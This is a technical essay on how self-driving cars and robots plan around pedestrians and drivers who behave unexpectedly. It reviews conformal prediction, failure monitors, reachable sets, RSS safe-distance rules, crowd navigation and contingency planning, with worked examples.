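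The guarantee also holds only on average over many forecasts. If 2% of pedestrians turn back, a 95% circle could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee.

The car's own behaviour can also invalidate the bound. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) point out that a vehicle that allows for uncertainty moves differently, so people respond to it differently and the old prediction errors no longer represent their behaviour. They recalibrate repeatedly as the vehicle's behaviour changes, and give conditions under which this process stabilises. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) recalibrates using simulated people who react to the robot's latest plan, so its bounds depend on how realistic those simulated people are.

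Adaptive conformal prediction changes the radius as new errors arrive. A simple version is

new q = old q + η(miss − α),

where miss is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With an α of 5% and an η of 10 centimetres, each miss widens the circle by 9.5 centimetres and each success shrinks it by half a centimetre. The radius stays level on average when one forecast in twenty misses.

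Under suitable conditions, this keeps the long-run share of misses close to the target even if behaviour changes. It does not protect against the first misses after a change, because the circle widens only after the forecast has failed. The forecast for the woman who turns back ends up wrong by about 5 metres. Widening a 1.2-metre circle to 5 metres would take 40 misses, or four seconds at ten forecasts a second, but the car reaches her in three. A larger η would change the radius faster but also make it fluctuate more in ordinary traffic.

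Engineers can also use conformal prediction to decide how much ensemble disagreement should trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not guarantee that the alarm will catch unfamiliar ones. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that a strict version missed many unfamiliar conditions in practice.

### Which errors change the plan

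Displacement error measures only the distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. A 4-metre error about someone on the far pavement therefore scores eight times worse than a half-metre error about someone walking beside the car's path, even though the first may not affect the car and the second can make the difference between a safe pass and a collision.

*Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) compares two equally inaccurate forecasts of an oncoming vehicle. Both had a final displacement error of 0.15, but one predicted that the vehicle would veer into the controlled vehicle's path and the other that it would veer away. The cost of the controlled vehicle's plan was more sensitive to the first forecast (0.90) than to the second (0.21). The paper's revised score penalises the first forecast about a third more heavily.

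Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, score errors by regret, which is how much better the best action would have been, in hindsight, than the action the machine took. Rewards are hard to compare between situations, so their version uses probabilities:

regret = probability of the best action − probability of the action taken.

The machine's own planner calculates both probabilities using what the people actually did. If the planner would still have chosen the same action, that action has low regret, however wrong the forecast was.

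Across 96 simulated driving scenes, the 20 with the highest regret had only a 35% overlap with the 20 that had the highest displacement error. In one scene with high displacement error but not high regret, the predictor kept forecasting that a distant vehicle would change lanes. In a high-regret scene, it forecast that a stopped truck would move off, and the car hit something while changing lanes.

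Retraining the predictor on 20 high-regret scenes cut the simulated cost of collisions by 65% in difficult test scenes, compared with 33% for 20 random scenes. There were only three difficult test scenes, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Calculating regret requires knowing what everyone did, so it can be used to find failures in recorded drives but not to detect them onboard as they happen.

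*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) connected several predictors to two planners in a simulator and also found that more accurate forecasts did not always improve the driving. Some smaller versions of the predictors, with up to 86% fewer parameters, did as well as the originals or better. The driving also depended on whether forecasts stayed consistent from one moment to the next, which standard benchmarks do not test. The other road users replayed recorded movements, so the experiment could not show how they would have reacted to the car.

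*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planning succeeded more often when predictors' confidence closely matched their actual errors, although the routes became somewhat longer and slower.

An onboard system can check whether better information would change what it does. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates several interpretations of a scene and estimates how much the car's plan would improve if it knew which was right. The car consults a slower, more capable model only when the expected improvement justifies the delay. In simulation, this halved unnecessary requests compared with consulting the model at fixed intervals. The paper deals with unidentified objects, but the test would also suit uncertain predictions of what people will do.

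### False alarms and the time left

Like Uber's one-second braking delay, any monitor trades fewer false alarms for a slower response. A widely used approach is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which builds up evidence from successive errors:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log[g(e) ÷ f(e)]).

Here e is the latest error, f(e) is how likely that error is when the predictor is working, and g(e) is how likely it is when the predictor has failed. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. One odd error usually has little effect, but a run of them triggers the alarm.

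A working predictor also has periods of larger errors. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that errors switch between a low and a high range, with the high range accounting for 6% to 42% of errors depending on the model and dataset. A fixed threshold for detecting failure therefore triggers too many false alarms on busy streets or detects failures too slowly on quiet ones. Their detector adjusts the threshold to the current range. In one simulation, this cut the average worst-case detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 time steps, with a false alarm about every 2,200 steps.

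At ten steps a second, that means a delay of 1.1 seconds and a false alarm roughly every four minutes. The detector was also given information about what errors to expect after a failure. In a separate test, removing that information lengthened the delay from 8.2 to 12.4 steps.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents a detector for cases unfamiliar to the system predicting people's movements. As the alarm threshold rises, the average time between false alarms grows at least exponentially, while the guaranteed limit on detection delay grows only linearly. In practice, false alarms remained common. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases, the detector also flagged 24% of familiar ones on motorways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense, less orderly traffic. If one case in a thousand is unfamiliar, the 39%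 rate means about 400 false alarms for every correct one.

The delay in one of their tests was 17.5 steps, or 1.75 seconds at ten steps a second. In the example, the car must start braking within about 2.2 seconds of the woman turning. If braking began immediately after the alarm, an alarm at 1.1 seconds would let the car stop with 9 metres to spare, and one at 1.75 seconds would leave 3.5 metres.

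She might trigger an alarm sooner than that, since the tests used subtle disturbances averaging half a metre. But a monitor cannot calculate the full error of a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed. To react in time, it has to check shorter forecasts, and over those shorter periods a person just starting to turn looks much like one slowing down.

A late alarm is less useful at higher speeds. At 30 km/h, a warning one second before impact gives a car just enough room to stop with firm braking, provided the brakes act within about 0.2 seconds. With the same warning and braking at 50 km/h, the car would still hit the person at about 26 km/h. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 100 knots, get about 100 metres closer with every second of delay, and neither can stop. However, they can often detect each other from much further away than a car can detect that a pedestrian on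 the pavement has changed their mind.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the alarm triggers. Braking hard every four minutes would be intolerable and could cause rear-end crashes, but easing off the accelerator that often would cause little trouble. A car can therefore respond gently to weak evidence and brake hard when the evidence becomes strong. Some planners make the response gradual by continuously updating an estimate of how reliable their model of the person is, and predicting a wider range of movements as that estimate falls.

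## How much misbehaviour should a vehicle allow for in advance?

A late alarm matters less if the car has planned conservatively from the start, so that its plan is already safe whatever a pedestrian does. The planner works out everything she could do, likely or not, and always keeps a way to avoid hitting her. It doesn't need to predict her intentions, so it can't fail by predicting them wrongly. But people could do so many things that a car allowing for all of them would barely move, so engineers have to decide which to leave out.

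### Everything a person could do

A reachable set contains all the positions a person or vehicle could physically occupy by a given time. Suppose the woman who is half a metre past the centre line, walking away from the car's lane at 1 metre per second, can accelerate in any direction at up to 2 metres per second squared. After t seconds, she could be up to t² metres from where steady walking would have taken her. After one second, she must still be at least half a metre beyond the centre line. After two, she could be 1.5 metres inside the car's lane. After three, the set is 18 metres across and covers the whole width of the road.

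For vehicles, software usually builds the set in small steps. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, use the rule

R(k) = A R(k − 1) ⊕ B U.

R(k) is the set of possible positions and velocities after k steps, and R(0) is the current measurement with its possible error. A carries each state forward by one step. U is the set of accelerations the driver might choose, and B converts them into changes of position and velocity. The symbol ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other.

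The exact set of states a vehicle could reach soon becomes unwieldy, so the software encloses it in a simpler shape, such as an ellipse. This shape has to contain every state the vehicle could really reach, so it also includes some that the vehicle couldn't. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) warns that this excess can become a problem over long periods.

Computing time is another limit. In *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, Das and Ornik (2026) took 0.46 seconds to compute the full set of places a small simulated vehicle could reach over the next 1.65 seconds. Their shortcut took 0.15 seconds because it computes only how far the vehicle could go in one direction, such as towards the robot. In the directions they report, the shortcut's answer fell up to 4.8% short of the full set, so a planner using it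 would need some extra margin to keep a strict guarantee.

Set-based prediction is attractive because it lets a planner prove, under stated assumptions, that a manoeuvre is free of collisions. Althoff and Magdici point out in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that a planner using probabilities can only estimate the chance of a collision. Koschi, Pek and colleagues extended the method to pedestrians, so that a plan remains safe even if a pedestrian leaves the most likely path.

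The car can keep driving when the woman's set first touches its lane. It is 25 metres away and needs about 11 metres to stop from 30 km/h, including half a second to respond. It can recompute the set a moment later and brake only when waiting any longer would leave no room to stop. If she has kept walking, the new set starts further from the lane.

Traffic is harder to plan for. If a driver is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3, the car could be anywhere along a stretch of nearly 50 metres three seconds later. An oncoming driver could also swerve across the centre line. An autonomous car that avoided every position these drivers could reach would be unable to use an ordinary two-way road. This is one form of what roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

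Researchers shrink the sets by assuming that people mostly obey the law. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a prediction tool from the Technical University of Munich, allows for full braking, full acceleration and any lane change, but only within the traffic rules. When it detects that a driver has broken a rule, it drops that rule from its predictions for that driver, which enlarges the set. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, therefore promise to cover all "acceptable" behaviour, but not all possible behaviour. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes the excluded behaviour as acts for which only the other road user would be to blame.

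### A safe distance with assumptions built in

The best-known attempt to choose these exclusions openly is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the drivers around it from hitting it, so no one can guarantee that it will never crash. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes. They want to prove that a car meets this standard because test driving is too slow. Showing that a car causes less than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

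Their simplest rule covers one car following another. The smallest safe gap between them is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B,

or zero if that comes out negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b, the least it will brake afterwards
- B, the most the front car will brake

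The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 4 or more. The front car brakes at 8 or less. The safe gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres,

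or about two seconds of driving.

Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s². It stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so the rear car is 5 metres short and hits it at about 23 km/h. This assumes the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s². If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it stops with 22 metres to spare. A broken assumption therefore causes a crash only if the margin in the other assumptions is too small to make up for it.

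A car that follows this rule cannot hit the car in front. A rear-end collision can happen only after the gap has fallen below the safe distance. At that moment, the rear car by definition still has just enough room to respond and stop, so it avoids a collision if it brakes as required until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this result for following and braking with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

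The argument relies on the rear car being able to stop and stay stopped, so it does not carry over to fixed-wing aircraft.

The choice of B determines how hard the vehicle ahead can brake before the car may be unable to avoid hitting it. Raising B from 8 to 10 in the example adds 5 metres to the gap. With no limit, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still, and the gap grows to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject having no limit because traffic could not flow normally, and argue that regulators should set the values.

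### Which acts are foreseeable?

The engineering body IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It counts behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", according to an overview from IEEE (2022). For a set of common situations, the standard lists which limits on other people's movement a safety model has to consider. When the car is following another vehicle, the limit is how hard the driver ahead might brake. When a pedestrian is crossing, the limits include their top speed, response time and how quickly they can change direction.

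Under the standard, an illegal act can still be foreseeable. The situations it covers include pedestrians who cross against a signal and drivers who ignore one. In this respect, the standard is more demanding than a method that assumes everyone obeys the rules until they are seen breaking them.

However, the standard tells developers which limits to consider without setting required values. The working group's literature review found maximum pedestrian speeds of 1.8 metres per second for walking, 4 for jogging and 12.4 for running, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. In two seconds, a person could cover less than 4 metres at the walking speed and nearly 25 at the running speed. A developer who chooses the jogging figure does not require the car to be safe when someone sprints into the road.

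IEEE has since amended the standard. According to a May status report by IEEE (2026), the amendment, 2846a, adds situations and types of road user. The approved draft was then on sale, and the formal version was due that summer. In April, IEEE (2025) had published a companion guide, IEEE 3321, on how to choose and check the values.

Following either document does not guarantee that a car will be safe. Errors in perception and prediction are outside the scope of IEEE 2846, according to the working group's page. A car could therefore make sensible assumptions about pedestrians and still fail to recognise one, as Uber's car did in Tempe.

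### Objections to fixed limits

Developers mostly choose the values, which are open to dispute. In May 2026, all eight voting members of the working group were companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators attended only occasionally, as observers. German rules, however, let an automated lane-keeping system assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. In 2022, IEEE knew of only one other such assumption in regulation. Regulators also test cars against events they consider foreseeable, which limits how optimistic a developer's assumptions can be.

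Even an honest developer may not know the right value. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists reasons why braking varies, including worn tyres, wet brakes, slopes and ice. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded this study of RSS. A car cannot measure the brakes of the vehicle in front. In the paper's calculations for two cars at 25 metres per second, the safe gap ranged from 1.4 metres, when the rear car had excellent grip and the front car very little, to 727 metres, when the rear car was on ice, a distance that buyers would not accept on a dry road.

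Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own limits. A car would leave a much longer gap on a hill in freezing weather than on flat, dry tarmac. The proof then holds as long as the car picks the right category. The remaining uncertainty is confined to a question that engineers can test, such as whether the car can detect when the road may be icy.

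They also found that the original formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars stop. If the rear car has much better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. Suppose the rear car in the example brakes at 8 and the front car at only 4. The original formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the cars need about 1.9 metres. The corrected version covers this case.

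A deeper objection is that a car can avoid blame and still cause harm. In one RSS example, a pedestrian waits at a red signal while a car approaches on green. The car is allowed to drive as though she will stay there. It must brake if she steps out when it is further away than its safe distance, but it is not responsible if she steps out when it is closer and it hits her.

The same reasoning can be applied to the woman who turns back, assuming cars have priority on the road. With the response time and braking from the earlier example, the car's safe distance at 30 km/h is about 15 metres. At the speeds Nie and colleagues measured, she crosses back over the centre line 1.6 seconds after turning, when the car is 12 metres away. If the car responds only then, it hits her at about 11 km/h and is not to blame. If it brakes soon after she turns, it stops well short of her.

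RSS does require a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, but only once the situation is already dangerous, so this rule would not make the car slow down earlier. The better reply is that RSS is meant to work alongside a separate driving policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say its limits are designed for extreme cases and that the policy should rarely need them. A car that also predicts what the woman will do can brake when she turns, with the limits as a backup if the prediction is wrong. This reply holds only if developers treat the limits as a minimum, but a developer whose car meets that minimum already has a defence after a crash.

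People the car cannot see are the hardest case. RSS lets a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump out. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop for a child who appears 5 metres ahead only if it is travelling at 18 km/h or less, and for one who appears 2 metres ahead only at about 9 km/h or less. The robotaxi that hit the child in Santa Monica was travelling at 27 km/h.

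Koopman and colleagues argue that driving at 9 km/h past every parked car would be intolerable. Extreme caution can also be dangerous. *Don't double it* (2026) notes that planners that assume the worst about every hidden space can cause deadlock in dense traffic and make the car unpredictable to others.

Two good replies both make the assumption depend on evidence. Koopman and colleagues would have the car slow down when children are nearby, and slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street. It should surely also slow down near a school at drop-off time. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* describes a car that keeps a record of what its sensors have covered as its view changes. If a gap was visibly empty a moment ago and nobody has entered since, nobody is hiding there now. This does not help with a child who gets out of another car, as happened in Santa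 Monica, because she was inside the hidden area all along.

### Margins that grow with the evidence

A fixed limit treats a steady driver and an erratic one alike. Yang and colleagues start with a very small reachable set for each driver, assuming that the driver accelerates or brakes at no more than 0.2 metres per second squared, with even gentler sideways movement. Their software checks each driver's acceleration every 0.08 seconds. When the acceleration falls outside the assumed range, the software widens the range just enough to include it, which enlarges the reachable set.

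The car also plans two paths at once, an efficient one based on the most likely forecast and a safe one that stays clear of the reachable sets. The paths are identical for the first 0.4 seconds, so the car never commits to the efficient path without having the safe one available.

Yang and colleagues tested this in a motorway simulation based on recorded traffic, in which a driver changes lanes, pauses, and then cuts across abruptly as the car arrives. They used 11 starting distances and ran each three times.

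| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average speed (m/s) | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely forecast only | 27% | 19.9 | 0.3 |
| Fixed limit of 3 m/s², two paths | 0% | 15.8 | 6.5 |
| Growing sets, one path | 0% | 14.3 | 5.6 |
| Growing sets, two paths | 0% | 19.3 | 1.5 |

The full method never crashed and was almost as fast as the planner that treated its forecast as correct. Its speed came from combining small sets with a second path. The planner that used growing sets with only one path was the slowest.

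These results are promising, but they come from only 33 runs, all versions of the same cut-in. Even with no collisions in those runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 9%. The advantage also depends on good sensors. When the researchers increased the variance of the sensor noise tenfold, the car still avoided collisions but slowed to 15.9 metres per second, about the same as with the fixed limit. They also tested the method with two one-tenth-scale vehicles, and the automated one overtook safely while the other swerved into its path.

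The theoretical guarantee holds only while drivers stay within the range of behaviour the software has learned, and the software widens that range only after a driver has exceeded it. It can widen the range within a tenth of a second, much faster than the failure detectors that need a run of bad forecasts. Even so, a driver who has been steady for a minute and then swerves from the next lane may leave too little room for any response. A fixed limit would have kept the autonomous car further away throughout.

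Margins calibrated on past data have a similar weakness. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) uses conformal prediction to certify the clearance around a planned path, but its guarantee does not yet cover a car whose choices change what happens next.

A car can prepare for the first surprise by holding some of its braking and steering in reserve. *Uncertainty-Responsive Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Dynamic Environments* (Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg) describes a controller with three settings, from comfortable to aggressive. It normally plans with gentle limits. If another road user moves in a way the car didn't predict and the gentle limits can no longer guarantee a safe path, the controller switches to the mildest setting that can. In the paper's one reported simulation, a driver made an emergency lane change, and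 the controller avoided a collision by moving up one setting. Passengers would have a rougher ride only on the rare occasions when someone did something the car had not allowed for.

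## When can a vehicle keep pursuing its goal around a person it cannot predict?

Keeping wide margins around people slows a vehicle down, and in a crowd it can stop the vehicle from making any progress. The alternative is to keep optimising for the vehicle's goal. An optimising planner can be very cautious if it has accurate estimates of the risks, but those estimates are difficult to obtain.

### Why robots freeze in crowds

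In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem, which affects robots that predict each person's path separately, as though people would walk the same way whether or not the robot was there. According to Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), the further ahead such a robot predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy, until every path looks unsafe. The robot then stops or makes a long detour, although there is usually a way through.

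People get through crowds by making room for one another, and a robot whose forecasts ignore this will miss gaps that would open for it. Even if it knew exactly where everyone would walk in its absence, it would find no gap in a group approaching shoulder to shoulder. It would then go all the way around people who might gladly have let it through.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, therefore forecast the robot's path and everyone else's together:

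P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × P(person 2's path) × …

The term ψ makes near-collisions unlikely. For every pair and every moment, it includes the factor 1 − α exp(−d/(2h²)), where d is the distance between them, h sets the width of the safety margin and α sets its strength. If α is 0.99 and h is 0.5, the factor is 0.01 when both are in the same spot, 0.64 when they are half a metre apart and 0.98 at two metres. Paths that run into each other therefore become very improbable, but paths on which both sides bend a little stay plausible. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own, and repeats the calculation.

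The test took place in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where the robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was managing to avoid the other, and the operator had to stop the robot.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperative, one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
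| Cooperative, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

The planner that ignored cooperation often made the robot creep along the walls to avoid people, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to do that safely. A more cautious planner moved the robot only straight ahead, and only when the way was clear. It was always safe but could not get through crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square metre. People driving the robot by remote control did better than any of the software.

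The gap between 63% and 19% is too large to be chance, although an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd. It is less clear whether the result applies to cars. The robot could stop in half a second, so when it misjudged whether someone would move, it usually came to an awkward halt. A car at 30 km/h needs more than three times as long to stop, even with firm braking, and does far more harm if it doesn't stop in time.

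### Counting on people to react

Driving software can also account for people's reactions. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues trained models to predict how other road users would respond to a path the car might follow.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses a model of how other drivers respond to the car's own plan. The planner makes many random variations on the car's current plan. For each one, it runs the prediction model several times to get a range of plausible responses from other drivers, then calculates the expected penalty. It blends the variations into one plan, giving the most weight to those with the lowest penalties, carries out the first step and starts again. In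 simulation, this was safer and more efficient than predicting first and planning afterwards.

The car can also learn about people by moving. Inching forward at a merge, for example, shows whether the driver behind will make room. The software needs no special rule for this because it already chooses actions by their expected outcomes, and a small movement that reveals what the driver will do makes bad outcomes less likely later.

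A plan that relies on other people reacting to the car is dangerous if they don't react. Mustafa and colleagues warn that planners of this general type can become too aggressive because they treat the car as a leader and assume everyone else will adapt to it. Training data may strengthen this bias. Drivers often pull out because they have seen someone slow down for them, so a model trained on recordings can wrongly learn that pulling out makes people slow down.

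People who have not noticed the car cannot react to it, as often happened in the virtual-reality encounters that Nie and colleagues recorded. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) describes a planner that estimates the probability that the person is concerned about the danger and updates it based on how they move.

Even when people do react, the result may be unfair to them. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly manipulate a human driver. Someone who brakes because a car edged towards them has been pressured into giving way, but a planner that measures only its own delay will score this as a success. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports that cars were becoming more aggressive as researchers adopted planners based on game theory, and proposes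 making courtesy part of what the car optimises.

The practical gains have also been smaller than the theory suggests. According to *INTERACT* (2026), accurate prediction models have so far improved interactive planning only marginally, partly because most of them ignore what the car itself is about to do.

### When optimising means braking

Suppose that braking has a penalty of 1, a collision has a penalty of 10,000, and braking always prevents the collision. If p is the probability that driving on causes a collision, driving on has an expected penalty of 10,000 × p, so braking is better whenever p is above 0.01%. With these penalties, the car brakes even if it is 99.98% sure that driving on would be safe, without a separate rule about caution.

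But the decision now depends on very small probabilities. If the planner estimates the probability of a collision, p, at 0.005%, driving on has an expected cost of 0.5 and the car keeps going. If the true figure is 0.05%, the expected cost is 5 and the car should have braked. An engineer would need about 6,000 similar encounters without a collision to rule out 0.05% with 95% confidence, and if the behaviour is rare, there may not be that many to study.

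Supporters of fixed limits and supporters of optimising disagree about whether to trust the estimate, even when they agree on how bad a collision is.

An optimiser can include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose the planner's estimate is 0.005%, but there is a 20% chance that the true figure is ten times higher. The average is then 0.014%, so the car brakes. Any chance of such an error above one in nine is enough to make it brake. Wrongly driving on is also worse than wrongly braking. Driving on when p is really 0.05% adds 4 units of expected loss, whereas braking when p is really 0.005% adds only half a unit. A planner that accounts for its own possible errors will often behave much like a conservative one.

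This is the best argument for optimising, but it requires estimating the probability that the model is wrong about this particular person at this moment.

### Confidence that falls when people surprise the model

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) use how well a model has explained a person's recent movements to estimate how much to trust its predictions. Their example is a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking.

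The software gives each possible move a score, Q. In the drone example, this is the length of the move plus the distance then remaining to the person's presumed goal, with a minus sign in front, so a detour scores worse than a direct step. The probability of each move is

P(move) ∝ exp(βQ).

When β is high, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the move with the best score, and when β is zero, it treats every move as equally likely. Researchers traditionally call β the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as confidence in the model, because the model can fail to predict sensible behavior, such as walking around a coffee spill that the drone has not detected.

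After each move, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each value of β:

new P(β) ∝ P(observed move, given β) × old P(β).

Suppose the woman crossing the street can walk on (Q = 0), stop (Q = −1) or turn back (Q = −2). The software initially assigns 90% probability to β = 3 and 10% to β = 0.2.

| Move | Probability if β = 3 | Probability if β = 0.2 | Forecast at the start | Forecast after she turns back once |
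|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 95.0% | 40.2% | 89.5% | 44.2% |
| Stop | 4.7% | 32.9% | 7.5% | 30.8% |
| Turn back | 0.24% | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.0% |

When she turns back, the probability of β = 3 becomes

(0.9 × 0.0024) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0024 + 0.1 × 0.269) ≈ 7%.

The forecast of the person's movements spreads out, so the car treats more of the road ahead as risky and slows down. If she had only stopped, the car's confidence would have fallen from 90% to 56%. Confidence recovers more slowly than it falls, so after turning back once, she would have to make six ordinary moves in a row to raise it above 90% again.

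The real system uses about ten values of β and gradually gives older observations less weight, so its confidence can rise or fall during an encounter. It forecasts several steps ahead, giving the probability that the person will be at each position at each moment. The planner rejects any point on the drone's path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%.

To test the adaptive method, researchers recorded 16 people walking a total of 48 paths and replayed each path with a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with one whose confidence was always high (β = 10) and one whose confidence was always low (β = 0.05). All three did about equally well when the person walked straight to a goal that was in the software's model. When the person walked around a coffee spill that was not in the model, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, and it stayed further away and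 arrived sooner than either of the others. When the person headed for a goal that was not in the model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

Adjusting confidence can improve both safety and speed, at least in a small room with one person and a drone whose planned speed is at most 0.25 metres per second. The recorded people could not react to the drone, and the method assumes that they would not. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration, but left crowds and two-way interaction for later work.

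The method has weaknesses that matter more for cars than for drones. The 1% limit is a hundred times the braking threshold in the earlier example. The planner also takes the highest risk at any one moment as the risk of the whole path. Suppose there is a 0.9% risk at each of five moments, and a different movement by the person would cause each collision. The total risk is 4.5%, but the planner counts it as 0.9% and accepts the path. Fisac and colleagues reply that the drone keeps replanning and can change course as the risk grows. That works for a slow drone, but by then a car may not have room to stop.

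Low confidence also does not reveal what the person is doing instead. With β = 0.2, the model treats each move as close to a random choice. If the woman has to move back four more times to reach the car's path, the model puts the probability at only about 0.5%, although someone returning to the kerb will probably make all four moves. The car would brake if its threshold were 0.01%, but it would keep going under the drone's 1% limit.

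One remedy is to update the estimate of her goal as well as β. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) updates both together, using a graphics processor to sample fast enough for real-time use. If the kerb behind her is on the list of possible goals, the software can recognise that she is going back to it.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, apply a similar idea to drivers. Their planner estimates a hidden characteristic of the other driver, such as aggressiveness, and requires a safety margin of

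fixed minimum + κ × variance of the estimate,

where κ sets how much uncertainty widens the margin. The planner also favours actions that reduce the variance, so the car probes while it is unsure and gets on with the manoeuvre once it has learned enough. In 5,000 simulations, this planner had the highest success rates and lowest collision rates of those compared. It succeeded in 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of crossings at junctions without signals, with collisions in 1.2% and 1.4%.

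Those collision rates would be terrible on a real road, though the simulated encounters may be much harder than ordinary traffic. A bigger concern is the assumption that the driver's characteristic stays fixed throughout the encounter, so the planner's predicted uncertainty about it can only shrink. The car could therefore leave too little room for a driver who seems patient and then cuts in. Discounting old observations, as Fisac and colleagues do, would help.

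### One first move that suits every outcome

Contingency planning reduces the need for accurate probabilities. The planner prepares a separate path for each thing the person might do, but all the paths begin with the same movement. They separate only once the car can tell which case it is in. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review many versions, which broadly solve this problem:

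minimise the sum of (weight of each case × cost of its path),

provided that every path is safe in its own case and that the car's actions are identical until the cases become distinguishable. The weights can come from predicted probabilities. They affect how fast or comfortable the plan is, but a low weight does not excuse the planner from keeping the path safe.

In the street example, the woman may walk on, stop or turn back. The car can hold its speed for about 1.7 seconds before it has to start braking or commit to passing her. If it eases off at 1 metre per second squared instead, it has about 2.7 seconds. That gives it an extra second to see what she does, and delays it by less than a second if she walks on. Easing off is therefore a good first move in all three cases, even if the software has badly misjudged how likely each one is.

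By the same logic, interacting with other drivers is safer when the car can still back out. With the costs used earlier, a car that cannot abandon a merge once it has started needs to be 99.99% sure of avoiding a collision, but one that can still drop back only needs to find out in time whether the other driver is making room.

Zheng and colleagues contrast contingency planning with reactive planning, in which the car follows its normal plan until it detects a change, such as a driver cutting in, and then switches to a fallback. If the car detects the change too late, no available action will prevent a crash. Contingency planning is meant to keep the car out of such positions.

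Recent work combines the method with learned predictions. In *CoPlanner* (2025), the car follows the same short initial path for all plausible futures and branches later. *CogDrive* (2025) requires the first phase of the plan to be safe for every predicted intention, not just the most likely one. Another example is the two-path planner that Yang and colleagues tested on a simulated motorway, where the second path let it drive faster than the one-path version.

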